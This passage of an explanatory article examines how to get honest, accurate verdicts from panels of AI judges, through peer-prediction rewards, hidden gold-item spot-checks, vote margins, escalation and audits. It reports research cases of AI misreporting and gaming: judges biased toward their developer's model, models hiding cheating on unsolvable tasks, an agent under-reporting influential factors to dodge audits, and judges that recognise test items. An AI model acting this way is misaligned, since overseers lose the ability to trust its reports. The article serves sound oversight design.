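5. The generator, which receives requests for both correct and incorrect answers, earns a reward when the majority verdict matches the request.

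In step 4, the software multiplies each verdict's probability by exp(0.1 × g), where g is how fast the payment rises with that probability, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If a discriminator gives "correct" a probability of 60%, and g is 2 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", one update raises the probability of "correct" to 65%. The process adjusts the models' probabilities on the questions under test without changing their parameters.

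Chen and colleagues compared the result with four ways of choosing answers without peer rewards. These used the generator's probabilities, the discriminator's probabilities, the product of the two, or a game that rewards a generator and a discriminator for agreeing. In every case the three models then took a majority vote. The table adds the best single discriminator before any updates:

| Benchmark | Best single discriminator | Majority of discriminators | Best of the four baselines | Majority after peer rewards |
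|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.4% | 84.2% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 82.9% | 70.7% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.7% | 50.8% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 17.4% | 9.2% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The baselines include a majority vote on the original verdicts, so voting alone can't explain these gains, but that vote was easy to beat. On ARC-Challenge, one discriminator was right 83% of the time and the others less than 60%, so the weaker models could outvote the best one. Following the best model alone would have provided 12 of the 16 points that peer rewards gained over the majority. Peer rewards beat the best single discriminator by 1 to 8 points. The GPQA result is hard to interpret, because every method in the table scored below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options.

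The experiment also doesn't show that the determinant payment produced the gains. On ARC-Challenge, the discriminators' accuracies started at 57%, 60% and 83% and all ended at 85% or 86%, so the models seem to have moved towards one another's answers. Averaging their probabilities might have had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues didn't test averaging, or a reward for agreement in place of the determinant payment.

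Their sample of eight verdicts illustrates the danger of convergence. Before the updates, the majority rejected three of the eight answers, two of which were correct. Afterwards it accepted all eight, including both wrong ones. Two of the three discriminators had at first rejected one of the wrong answers, but all three now accepted it. The panel's score rose from five out of eight to six, which a judge would also get by accepting everything. Eight items are too few to show whether this happens generally.

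### Which guarantee needs independence?

Chen and colleagues assume that discriminators are conditionally independent because they run and process their inputs separately. Kohli and others measured correlated errors among separately run judges, which contradicts this. The assumption was especially unlikely to hold for this panel because two of its three discriminators were built on Qwen models, and one of those was the same model as the generator.

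Without conditional independence, as with any use of the determinant payment, honesty remains a dominant strategy, but the payments no longer rank the discriminators by quality. The majority verdict may also be unreliable even when all three discriminators are honest, because they may share a misconception.

More basically, the guarantee of honesty doesn't predict the improvement. It shows that a discriminator can't gain by distorting its conclusions. If the discriminators were honest from the start, the guarantee gives no reason for their verdicts to change, yet one discriminator's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 57% to 86%. Either it had been misreporting its conclusions, or the updates gave it information from the others. The updates also changed verdicts question by question, whereas the proof compares strategies that treat every question alike.

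Chen and colleagues also prove that the discriminators' behaviour converges to a unique truthful equilibrium, assuming they start close to truthful behaviour and stay there. Without that assumption, the equilibrium would not be unique, since discriminators that all reversed their verdicts would earn the same payments.

### Scoring written reviews

Researchers first used language models in peer prediction to score people's writing. Miller and colleagues' original mechanism requires the operator to know the probability of one report given another, which is impractical for text. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate this probability. A reviewer's score is the log-probability that the model assigns to another reviewer's text, given the first reviewer's text.

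A reviewer could score well by paraphrasing the paper's abstract, because other reviews mention the same topics. A second version therefore also shows the model the abstract, so that repeating it adds nothing to the score. Before scoring, another step rewrites each review in a standard style to avoid rewarding similar phrasing.

Lu and colleagues proved that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the language model's predictions are accurate enough. A careful reviewer's expected score exceeds a careless one's by at least the extra information that careful reading gives about the other review, minus the model's prediction error. The accuracy assumption is strong, as they acknowledge, because the model has to predict what a careful reviewer will write about an unfamiliar paper.

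The researchers tested both versions on reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR. When they replaced a human review with one by GPT-4, the average score fell, and it fell further with GPT-3.5. Including the abstract increased the drop for both models. The first version also gave lower scores to reviews that they had deliberately made less informative, both at ICLR and on the consumer site Yelp. The comparison between people and models is harder to interpret because the other review was written by a person, so a model's review could score badly for being unlike human reviews even if it was informative.

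The abstract plays the same role as the answer that a panel is judging. If the predicting model already has the warfarin answer, a judge whose reasons only repeat that answer would not help it predict another careful judge's reasons, but a judge that mentions the missing interaction could. This is a promising defence against judges that all respond to the same superficial feature, but only if the operator supplies that feature to the predicting model.

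After earlier work on human reviewers, Xu and colleagues (2025) used mutual information to evaluate language models' judgements without gold labels. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, cite that work as evidence that mutual-information scores are reliable, and use a related score for training. Three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answer a mathematics question in turn, each reading the earlier answers, and the last answer is the reference. An earlier answer's score is how much it raises the probability that the model that wrote it gives to the reference. Answers with lower scores lead to larger training updates.

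Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of problems. Feng and colleagues also tested training on majority-vote answers and report that it doesn't explain the gains. However, they trained on the test questions, without the correct answers. Their published algorithm also trains each earlier model on its own answer, and more strongly when that answer fits the reference poorly, which is puzzling because it should reinforce disagreement instead of correcting it. Much of the improvement may come from training the last model on the reference.

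For judges that rank answers, *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* proposes a reward based on how many pairs of answers two judges put in the same order. It proves that honest ranking gives the best chance of reaching any given score if the judges' private information is related in a certain way. One intended use is comparing language models' responses.

### From answers to verdicts

The evidence for using peer prediction to score participants' answers is fairly good in one setting, where a model is instructed to deceive and most of the others are honest. Peer prediction then usually gives the deceptive answers lower scores, and training on the scores restores some accuracy. Qiu and colleagues' results are strongest in mathematics and science.

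Their method may work less well on verdicts because a verdict contains little text. The answers in their experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, and the reasoning made up most of what the expert had to predict. Suppose two independent judges are each right 80% of the time, half of all answers are acceptable, and the expert bases its predictions on these figures. A judge then scores 0.31 when its verdict matches the other's and −0.45 when it doesn't. An honest judge averages 0.07, and one that accepts every answer without reading it averages −0.07, so the operator would need dozens of items to tell them apart. Asking judges for written reasons would provide more text to score, but it could also reward them for writing alike.

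The experiments by Qiu and colleagues did not reward evaluators either, although their theory includes payments that give experts a reason to report honest probabilities. Chen and colleagues did reward judges for their verdicts, and the panel chose better answers afterwards, but the judges had no stake in the outcome. None of these experiments was a direct test, which would give some judges a reason to misreport, such as a reward for favouring their own developer's model, and measure whether peer prediction makes their verdicts more honest.

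## Rewarding honest verdicts when some answers can be checked

Peer prediction is meant for panels without an answer key, but an operator can usually get trusted verdicts on a few items. The operator can mix these gold items in with the rest, unmarked, and reward each judge only for its verdicts on them. Economists call this spot-checking. A judge's reward then doesn't depend on the other judges, so coordinating with them doesn't increase it. Spot-checking also suits panels because the operator can use one physician's verdict on an item to check all five judges.

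### The smallest checking rate

Suppose a judge gains g whenever it misreports on an ordinary item, perhaps because its training rewarded it when its own developer's model won. On a gold item, the misreport gains nothing and costs the judge L. If a share p of the items are gold and the judge can't tell which, a misreport earns on average

(1 − p) × g − p × L.

Honesty is better when this is negative, which means

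p > g / (g + L).

More than half of the items must be gold if the penalty equals the gain, but just over 10% is enough if the penalty is nine times the gain. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same condition for language models, with an extra term for any difference in effort between a misleading report and an honest one.

The formula assumes that an honest judge is never penalized, but honest judges make mistakes, and the operator can't distinguish these from misreports. A judge that is 80% sure of its conclusion expects to lose L on 20% of gold items if it is honest and on 80% if it misreports. Misreporting adds only 0.6L to its expected penalty, so the rate must exceed g / (g + 0.6L), which is 62.5% for the smaller penalty and 15.6% for the larger one. When the judge is only 55% sure, even the larger penalty requires a rate of 53%, so checks deter misreporting least on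 the hardest items.

Checks must also be frequent enough to make careful reading worthwhile. Suppose half of the answers are acceptable and a correct verdict on a gold item earns one point. A judge that reads carefully and is right 80% of the time averages 0.8 points per gold item, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If the effort of reading is equivalent to losing 0.03 points per item, at least 10% of the items must be gold. For a language model, this loss could come from training that penalises long reasoning.

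### Rare checks with large penalties

The formula would allow an operator to check just over 1% of items if the penalty were 99 times the gain. The economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime implies the same trade-off between the chance of punishment and its severity.

In training, rare, severe penalties seem to work less well than frequent, milder ones. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to earn high scores from a flawed automatic grader. They audited some responses with a better grader and penalized the model for scores that the better grader didn't support. The audit rate multiplied by the size of the penalty was always 1. With audits of 2% of responses, the trained model's answers beat the original model's 67.2% of the time, hardly more than the 66.6% without audits. With audits of 20% and a penalty one tenth as large, they won 71.4%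 of the time. The rare penalties worked less well partly because a few heavily penalized responses dominated each training update. The model wrote answers rather than judging them, but training a judge with rare, large penalties could cause the same problem.

Larger penalties can also fail if another model decides what to check. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which an auditor gains reward for each error it catches and loses some for each check. If it gains 1 per catch and loses 0.1 per check, with no extra deduction for false alarms, the audited model behaves well 90% of the time in equilibrium, whatever the penalty. A larger penalty only makes the auditor check less often. An operator avoids this by fixing the share of gold items in advance.

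### Why adding peer prediction can require more checks

An operator who can check some items might use peer prediction on the rest. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved that under certain conditions this requires checking at least as many items as paying a fixed amount for unchecked items does. They studied students grading one another's work, with teaching assistants as the trusted graders.

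The argument starts from signals that all the judges can observe without effort, such as an answer's length. Suppose one of these signals has exactly the same statistical pattern as careful conclusions about quality. Any mechanism that uses only the reports must then reward both equally, so the judges do better by all reporting the signal and saving the effort. Therefore, no mechanism that works without prior knowledge of the judges' conclusions can guarantee that judges do best in the honest equilibrium.

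Checks can restore honesty, but they first have to outweigh what peer prediction pays for the cheap signal. In the earlier example, judges with 80% accuracy earned 0.18 per item for honesty under Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism and 0.50 for reporting length. Gao and colleagues score a checked item in much the same way, but against trusted verdicts. An honest judge then averages 0.30 per checked item, and a judge that reports length averages zero. If reading costs 0.03, the average rewards are:

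| | All judges honest | All judges report length |
|---|---|---|
| Checks alone | 0.30p − 0.03 | 0 |
| Checks and peer prediction | 0.30p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03 | 0.50(1 − p) |

The first row leaves out the fixed payment, which is the same for everyone. With checks alone, honesty earns more once the operator checks more than 10% of the items. With peer prediction on the rest, the threshold rises to 56%. Reporting length remains an equilibrium until the operator checks 66% of the items, because a judge that switches to honesty while the others don't loses its peer reward. With checks alone, honesty is also a dominant strategy.

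The general proof follows the same reasoning. The operator must either make the low-effort equilibrium less rewarding than honesty or eliminate it. Either option takes at least as many checks as getting one judge to be honest when its reward doesn't depend on its peers. The theorem requires that, if honest judging took no effort and no answers were checked, reporting the low-effort signal would be an equilibrium that rewards every judge at least as much as honesty. Gao and colleagues show that this condition holds for every mechanism they knew of that needs no prior knowledge of the judges' conclusions, if the judges share a noiseless low-effort signal that is equally likely to point to each verdict.

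### The assumptions behind the result

The most important assumption is that the judges' shortcuts agree. Suppose instead that their careless verdicts match on only 60% of items, compared with 50% by chance. Without any checks, peer prediction gives each judge a reward of 0.10 if all are careless. If all are honest, each gets 0.15 after subtracting the effort of reading. In this example, peer prediction needs checks to give honesty the higher reward only if careless verdicts match on more than 65% of items.

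The theorem also requires honesty to be the equilibrium with the highest reward. If the operator only needs honesty to be an equilibrium, peer prediction requires no checks in the example, because a judge that reports length while the others are honest gets no reward. This weaker guarantee might be enough for judges that start out honest and change gradually in training, but it doesn't protect against judges that start out relying on length.

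Gao and colleagues also hold the reward for a checked item fixed. A reward ten times larger would lower the required rate from 10% to 1% with checks alone, and from 56% to 11% with peer prediction. Changing the size of the reward therefore changes both rates, but the rate with checks alone remains lower.

### How many checks is peer prediction worth?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They measure a mechanism by the share of items an operator would have to check to motivate effort equally well. A spot-check equivalence of 0.4 means that the mechanism is worth checking 40% of the items. An operator with a set of gold items can estimate it as follows:

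1. Score the judges by peer prediction, and compute the correlation between their scores and their true accuracy.
2. Score the same judges using the trusted verdicts on a random share of the items, and compute the same correlation.
3. Adjust that share until the two correlations are equal.

A high correlation means the scores respond strongly to effort relative to their random variation. If there are no gold items, the operator can instead replace some of a judge's verdicts with random ones and measure how far its score falls. Xu and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent for a large group whose scores are normally distributed.

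They then simulated 50 workers who each labelled 50 of 500 items, using error rates from a real crowdsourcing dataset and paying workers by rank. At a moderate level of effort, paying for agreement worked as well as checking more than 60% of the items, and Correlated Agreement worked as well as checking slightly less than 50%. The determinant mechanism did poorly because its scores were very noisy. When everyone made little effort, all the peer prediction mechanisms were of little value, because each worker's score then depended on comparisons with careless answers.

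These results look much better for peer prediction, but the simulated workers always reported what they concluded, and careless workers made independent random errors. This helps explain why rewarding agreement did best, even though it can reward misreporting. The measure shows how well a mechanism rewards effort, but not whether honesty is a judge's best strategy.

Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the shared low-effort signal, the fixed reward for checks, and payments that add up item by item instead of depending on rank. They also argue that the theorem's condition already implies a spot-check equivalence of zero. But they accept that the theorem could be a strong criticism wherever low-effort signals exist, such as when people label AI answers by how authoritative they sound.

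AI judges probably fit the theorem's assumptions better than the simulation's, since they may share shortcuts. An operator can test this by asking the judges for quick verdicts without reasoning. If the quick verdicts agree with each other more often than careful ones do, peer prediction is likely to reward the shortcut.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. To catch workers copying answers from language models, they label the items with a language model and compare workers only on items that received the same label. This worked best against workers who simply copied or guessed. Different runs of the models still agreed more often than chance after this correction, so catching subtler cheating may require many trusted answers.

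### Gold items for AI judges

Only gold items that a judge can't recognise count towards the checking rate. Suppose 10% of the items are gold, but the judge recognises half of them and is honest on those. Only about 5% of the remaining items are gold, which is too few for even a penalty of nine times the gain to deter dishonesty. For that penalty to work, the operator would need to make about 18% of all items gold. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses this kind of uncertainty and finds that hiding whether a task is a test can both expose misaligned AI systems and make them behave better.

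The safest way to hide gold items is to choose them after the judges have reported. The operator draws a random sample of real items and asks a physician to assess them, so judges have no way to recognise the gold items beforehand. Gold items prepared in advance need the same sources, formats and lengths as ordinary ones. They should also be new, because a judge that saw an item and its answer in training can give the right verdict without assessing it.

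Gold items must also include the cases where a judge could gain from a dishonest verdict. Suppose a judge gains only from comparisons involving its own developer's model, which make up 500 of 10,000 items. Adding 1,000 gold items about other models would not deter it, but adding 56 about its developer's model would bring the checking rate on those comparisons to 10%. Gold items for medical answers should also include omissions such as the one in the warfarin answer. Otherwise a judge can earn the full reward by checking only what an answer contains.

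Trusted verdicts can be wrong, in which case the reward teaches the judge to repeat the error. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined 998 cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the answer key gave a different one. A model with access to authoritative sources found the key wrong on 238 of them and right on 653. An operator should therefore recheck a trusted verdict when most judges disagree with it, but shouldn't assume that the judges are right.

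When an item is too hard for a judge, penalties may encourage it to hide that it is guessing. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) describes a model of AI training in which penalties led to honest work on solvable tasks but to hidden cheating on unsolvable ones, unless honest reports of failure earned a large enough reward. An operator could let judges answer "can't tell" for partial credit. If a correct verdict earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, awarding 0.6 points for "can't tell" encourages judges to choose it when they are less than 60% sure.

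### When the verdict determines the check

An operator who checks items after the judges report can vary the checking rate with the verdict. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, show that this can save work. In their example, 80% of assignments are good, three students with 90% accuracy grade each one, and students earn a reward only when a trusted grader's check confirms their grade. A fixed checking rate has to be 50%, because a student who always reports "good" matches the trusted grader 74% of the time, nearly as often as an honest student (82%). With their formulas, the operator can instead check about 10% of "good" reports and 29% of "bad" ones, so the trusted grader has to assess only 18% of assignments.

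If a check can lower a judge's score but never raise it, the judge has reason to avoid the verdicts that trigger it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied models that report which parts of a prompt influenced their answer. When the checks concentrated on the parts reported as important, a simulated agent that maximised its score reported 37% of the influential parts as having no influence. Assigning 10% of the checks regardless of the report made about 98% of its reports truthful. A panel could have the same problem if physicians review only rejections, or only items the judges disagree on, so the operator should always check some items at random.

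The same study tested five commercial language models. They followed the incentives almost perfectly when the prompt stated the reward for each option, but much less closely when it only described the rule. Spot-checks may therefore have little effect on a judge that the operator can't train, unless the prompt states the rewards.

### Checks, peer prediction or neither

If the operator can get trusted verdicts on a random sample of the real items, it should usually reward the judges on that sample and leave out peer prediction. This may be practical even for a large batch, because a judge that learns from the rewards needs them only during training. The operator should continue some checks after training in case the judge behaves differently in use.

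Peer prediction is more useful when nobody can supply trusted verdicts. Qiu and colleagues had this situation in mind for models that may be able to exploit their evaluators. Peer prediction can also make sense when checks are very expensive, if a trial on gold items shows a high spot-check equivalence and the judges' quick verdicts don't match each other too often.

Incentives for honesty aren't needed when the judges have no stake in the outcome and nothing in their training or prompt rewards particular verdicts. Their errors are then a statistical problem, and gold items are better used to choose and weight the judges. This may take fewer trusted verdicts than providing incentives. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) proved that an operator can pick out most of the good items in a batch, with few bad ones among them, using a number of trusted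 ratings that doesn't grow with the size of the batch. Their result holds even if some raters are trying to mislead the operator, provided a fixed share are reliable.

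## Accepting, escalating and auditing the panel's verdict

After the panel votes, the operator must decide whether to act on the verdict, check it or pass the item to someone else. The size of the majority helps with this decision, but judges can make the same errors, so a large majority is less reliable than it looks. The operator therefore also needs trusted labels for a random sample of verdicts.

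### What the margin shows

The margin of a vote is the number of judges in the majority minus the number in the minority. Suppose the judges are independent, each is right with probability p, and both answers are equally likely in advance. A majority with margin d is then right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^d).

As before, each vote multiplies or divides the odds by p/(1 − p), so opposing votes cancel and only the margin matters. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of 14 judges with 70% accuracy who split 8–6. The margin is 2, so the majority is right with probability

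1 / (1 + (0.3 / 0.7)²) = 0.845.

Before anyone counts the votes, this panel's majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. An 8–6 split lowers that to 84.5%, the same as if only two judges had voted and agreed. By the same formula, a 3–2 majority on a panel of five is no more reliable than a single judge.

Shared errors weaken this inference most when the margin is large. In the earlier example with one misleading item in ten, the judges have an average accuracy of 74%. The table compares them with independent judges who are right 74% of the time on every item:

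| Vote | Majority right, independent judges | Majority right, one misleading item in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 74% | 74% |
| 4–1 | 96% | 89% |
| 5–0 | 99.5% | 90% |

Adding judges wouldn't make unanimity more reliable here, because the judges are as likely to be unanimously wrong on a misleading item as unanimously right on an ordinary one. About one unanimous verdict in ten is wrong. Kohli's nine real judges had a similar record, and were right 90.9% of the time when unanimous. An operator with gold items should therefore count how often the majority was right on them at each margin, instead of relying on the formula.

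Too few split votes can also be a warning sign that the judges share errors. In the misleading-item example, all five judges agree on 33% of items, compared with 22% for the independent judges. Easy items and unequal accuracy can also make split votes rarer, so Sasahara and colleagues treat missing disagreement as evidence of shared errors only after allowing for both.

### When agreement is a sign of correctness

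*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tests how well agreement among repeated answers from one model predicts correctness. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course ran models from the GPT-4.1 family on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. They collected 50 answers to each question from every model and prompt, 265,000 in all. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one.

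Higher agreement went with correctness in all twelve sets of runs that Ding analysed, some of which used the same model and prompt, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, high agreement was often misleading:

| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Most common answer wrong on those questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59–67% | 36–43% |
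| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

If 50 independent judges with 55% accuracy split 40–10 on a yes-or-no question, the majority would be right 99.8% of the time. The same split among repeated answers from one model is much weaker evidence, because the answers share the model's misconceptions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the GPT-4.1 data by simulating independent answers that followed the model's usual preferences on each question. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on GPQA. Most of that agreement therefore seems to reflect a stable preference for one wrong answer, so taking more samples would only confirm the error.

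Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions.

In a smaller test, Ding compared different models, as a panel would use, giving GPT-4.1 and three Claude models 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%), compared with the 38% expected by chance. All four models were wrong on six questions, although Ding notes that some answer keys may be faulty.

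These models answered hard questions rather than judging answers, and newer models have surpassed GPT-4.1, so the 48% figure is weak evidence about a current panel. Still, in a simulation, stopping once the answers agreed reduced the number of samples by 60% without raising the error rate.

### Accepting only unanimous verdicts

If accepting a bad answer is much worse than rejecting a good one, the operator can accept only answers that every judge accepts. This rule would have worked for the warfarin answer, because D and E would have blocked it.

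In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested unanimity on AI-written database queries. Fifteen open models each wrote queries for 82 requests to an online shop's database. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten test databases. The six best models then judged all 492 queries they had written, and the researchers tried all 63 possible panels of one to six judges.

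Ullah and Serwadda give the error rates only in charts, so the figures here are approximate. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best pairs and trios also accepted nearly all the correct queries, but at most about 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries, but also fewer correct ones.

This is weak support for small unanimous panels. The gap between the two acceptance rates was just under 40 points for the best single judges, and pairs and trios widened it only slightly. Five of the six models had written correct queries for almost every request, so there were few wrong queries to test the judges on. Ullah and Serwadda didn't report costs or test majority voting, so an operator can't tell whether accepting with four votes out of five would work better. Unanimity makes most sense when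 a person reviews rejected items, because a mistaken rejection then leads only to an unnecessary review.

### Letting judges abstain

A judge that would probably be wrong can help the panel by not voting. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, extends the jury theorem to judges who learn how reliable they are:

1. Each judge assesses a series of practice items and finds out after each one whether it was right.
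2. It calculates the probability that its accuracy is above one half. A judge that starts with no view of its accuracy and gets three items right and two wrong arrives at 66%.
3. On the real item, it votes only if that probability is above a threshold.

Karge proves that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows if the judges are independent, their average accuracy stays above one half by some margin, and competent judges always have some minimum chance of voting.

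Suppose 25 judges are right 75% of the time and another 25 are right 35% of the time. If judges vote only when they get more than half of 19 practice items right, about 99% of the stronger judges vote and 9% of the weaker ones do. The majority is then right about 99% of the time, compared with about 73% if everyone votes. Karge also proves a minimum accuracy for panels of any size, but it is only 17% in this case, which is too loose to be useful for a panel of five.

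This method in effect chooses judges, because a judge's confidence depends on its record, not on the item it is assessing. If judges A, B and C had excellent records, they would still vote on the warfarin answer despite having missed something. Karge tested the method in simulations but not on language models.

### Overturning some majorities

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify the cases in which a minority is right. Three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 1,754 questions separately and then debated for two rounds. They ended with a 2–1 split on 686 questions. The minority was right on 175 of those (25.5%), so always siding with it would give the wrong answer on about three-quarters of the split questions.

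The researchers trained a small classifier built from decision trees to decide when to overturn the majority. It used 22 features of each debate, such as how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the minority kept its position. Eight of them came from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments.

| Who decides | Correct overturns | Wrong overturns | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
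| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |
| GPT-4o, reading the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |

The classifier's gain is probably overstated, because He et al. chose a separate threshold for each of six benchmarks using the same predictions they then scored. The best single threshold for all six, which they also chose afterwards, gave a gain of 1.08 points. The method also needs labelled debates for training. Of the 39 correct overturns, 11 came from school mathematics, where it is relatively easy to see which side made a mistake.

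GPT-4o's result is a reason not to let another model settle close votes. When a minority of judges cites a specific fact, such as a drug interaction, the operator can have someone check that fact instead of asking which side argued better.

### Escalating to a stronger judge

In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), Jung and colleagues start with a cheap judge and move to a stronger one only when the cheap judge isn't confident enough. They use labelled items to set each judge's confidence threshold, so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a guaranteed rate. Even a weak judge can be good at predicting when it will agree with people. The guarantee covers accepted verdicts as a group, so agreement may be lower on some kinds of item. It also holds only if new items resemble the labelled ones.

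Escalation improves accuracy only if the stronger judge is right where the cheap one is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this in September and October 2026, with two decision models as the cheap first stage and LLM judges that cost 16 to 357 times as much as the second. Even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers, escalation beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. One reason is that the LLM judges repeated 96% of the most confident errors made by Jev, one of the decision models, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive LLM judges didn't increase the gain, which was then at most 1.7 points. Escalation of this kind is therefore mainly a way to save money.

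Escalating can also lower accuracy. In Ding's data, always using GPT-4.1 mini gave 40% accuracy on GPQA questions. Starting with a cheaper model and escalating when its answers disagreed gave at most 36%, because the most expensive model was less accurate than GPT-4.1 mini.

### Escalating to a person

A physician is less likely to share the judges' blind spots, but sees only the items that the operator sends. Suppose the physician is always right. The table uses the same two panels of five as before, and counts the remaining errors as a share of all items:

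| Sent to the physician | Independent judges: reviewed | Independent judges: errors left | Misleading items: reviewed | Misleading items: errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 11.4% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 3–2 splits | 37% | 1.8% | 26% | 8.0% |
| Every vote that isn't unanimous | 78% | 0.1% | 67% | 3.3% |

Reviewing the 3–2 splits removes more than four fifths of the errors when the judges are independent, but less than half when items are misleading, because large majorities then support many of the wrong verdicts. An operator who reviews only disagreements misses every unanimous error.

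### Detecting errors that models share

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) looked for ways to detect these errors. They tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on true and false claims from five datasets. They counted an error as shared when both models accepted the same false claim.

One of their checks needs no labels. The operator pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and each model judges the two separately. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check proves a shared error rate of at least 6%, but misses the other four errors because at least one model rejects the true claim, which makes its two verdicts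 consistent.

After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset, so a low count is not evidence that a panel is safe. Proper opposites are also hard to write for long answers, and the proof fails if both claims in a pair can be true.

To find which verdicts are wrong when two models agree, researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether a claim is true. They then trained a detector to pick out false claims among those that both models' probes accepted. They measured the detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen shared error above a randomly chosen correct acceptance, which is 0.5 for guessing.

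When the detector was trained and tested on claims from the same dataset, its average AUROC was 0.82 with the better type of probe. Of the 10% of claims it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. On datasets it wasn't trained on, its average AUROC fell to about 0.65. It still reached 0.83 on film reviews, but for some pairs of models it did worse than guessing. An operator should therefore test such a detector on any new kind of item before using it there.

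Detecting shared errors from both models' internal activity worked no better than using one model's. Within the same dataset, probes trained to recognise true claims did better than the shared-error detector, with an AUROC of 0.90. When labels from the target items are available, a better truth probe seems more useful than a separate detector. Without such labels, ranking claims by how close the probes came to rejecting them reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77. The probes and the detector both need access to a model's internal activity, which rules out most commercial judges.

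### How to audit a panel

An audit measures how often the panel is wrong on the items it actually judges:

1. After the panel has voted, draw a random sample of its verdicts, including unanimous ones.
2. Have a physician assess each sampled item without seeing the panel's verdict.
3. Compare the verdicts, and calculate error rates separately for acceptances and rejections and for unanimous and split votes.
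4. Calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be.
5. Repeat the audit regularly, and whenever the judges, the prompt or the kind of item changes.

The same sample can serve as the spot-checks that give judges a reason to be honest.

Finding no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is r, a sample of n items contains no errors with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately 3/n. For 300 items it is

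1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099,

or just under 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 items without an error. If the audit does find errors, the limit rises:

| Errors in 300 items | Error rate found | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

These limits apply only to the group the operator sampled from. To show that fewer than 1% of unanimous acceptances are wrong, the operator needs to check about 300 of them and find no errors.

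The operator can check a larger share of split verdicts than of unanimous ones, but must then weight each group's error rate by its share of all verdicts. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 verdicts are unanimous and 3,000 are split, and a physician assesses 150 of each. If 6 of the unanimous verdicts and 45 of the split ones are wrong, the error rates are 4% and 30%. The overall rate is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 30% = 11.8%, not the 17% that pooling the 300 items would give. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) similarly recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of item on which AI ratings predict human ratings poorly.

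If the physician auditing the panel is wrong on 5% of items, a perfect panel will appear to be wrong on 5%. A second physician can recheck the disagreements, but should also recheck some agreements. Otherwise the audit will correct the first physician's mistakes that make the panel look worse, but miss those where the panel made the same mistake.

### How far AI verdicts can replace trusted labels

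An operator may want to know what share of a chatbot's answers are acceptable, not just whether each verdict is right. The share that the panel accepts is a biased estimate, but labelled items can correct it:

true share = (share accepted − f) / (t − f).

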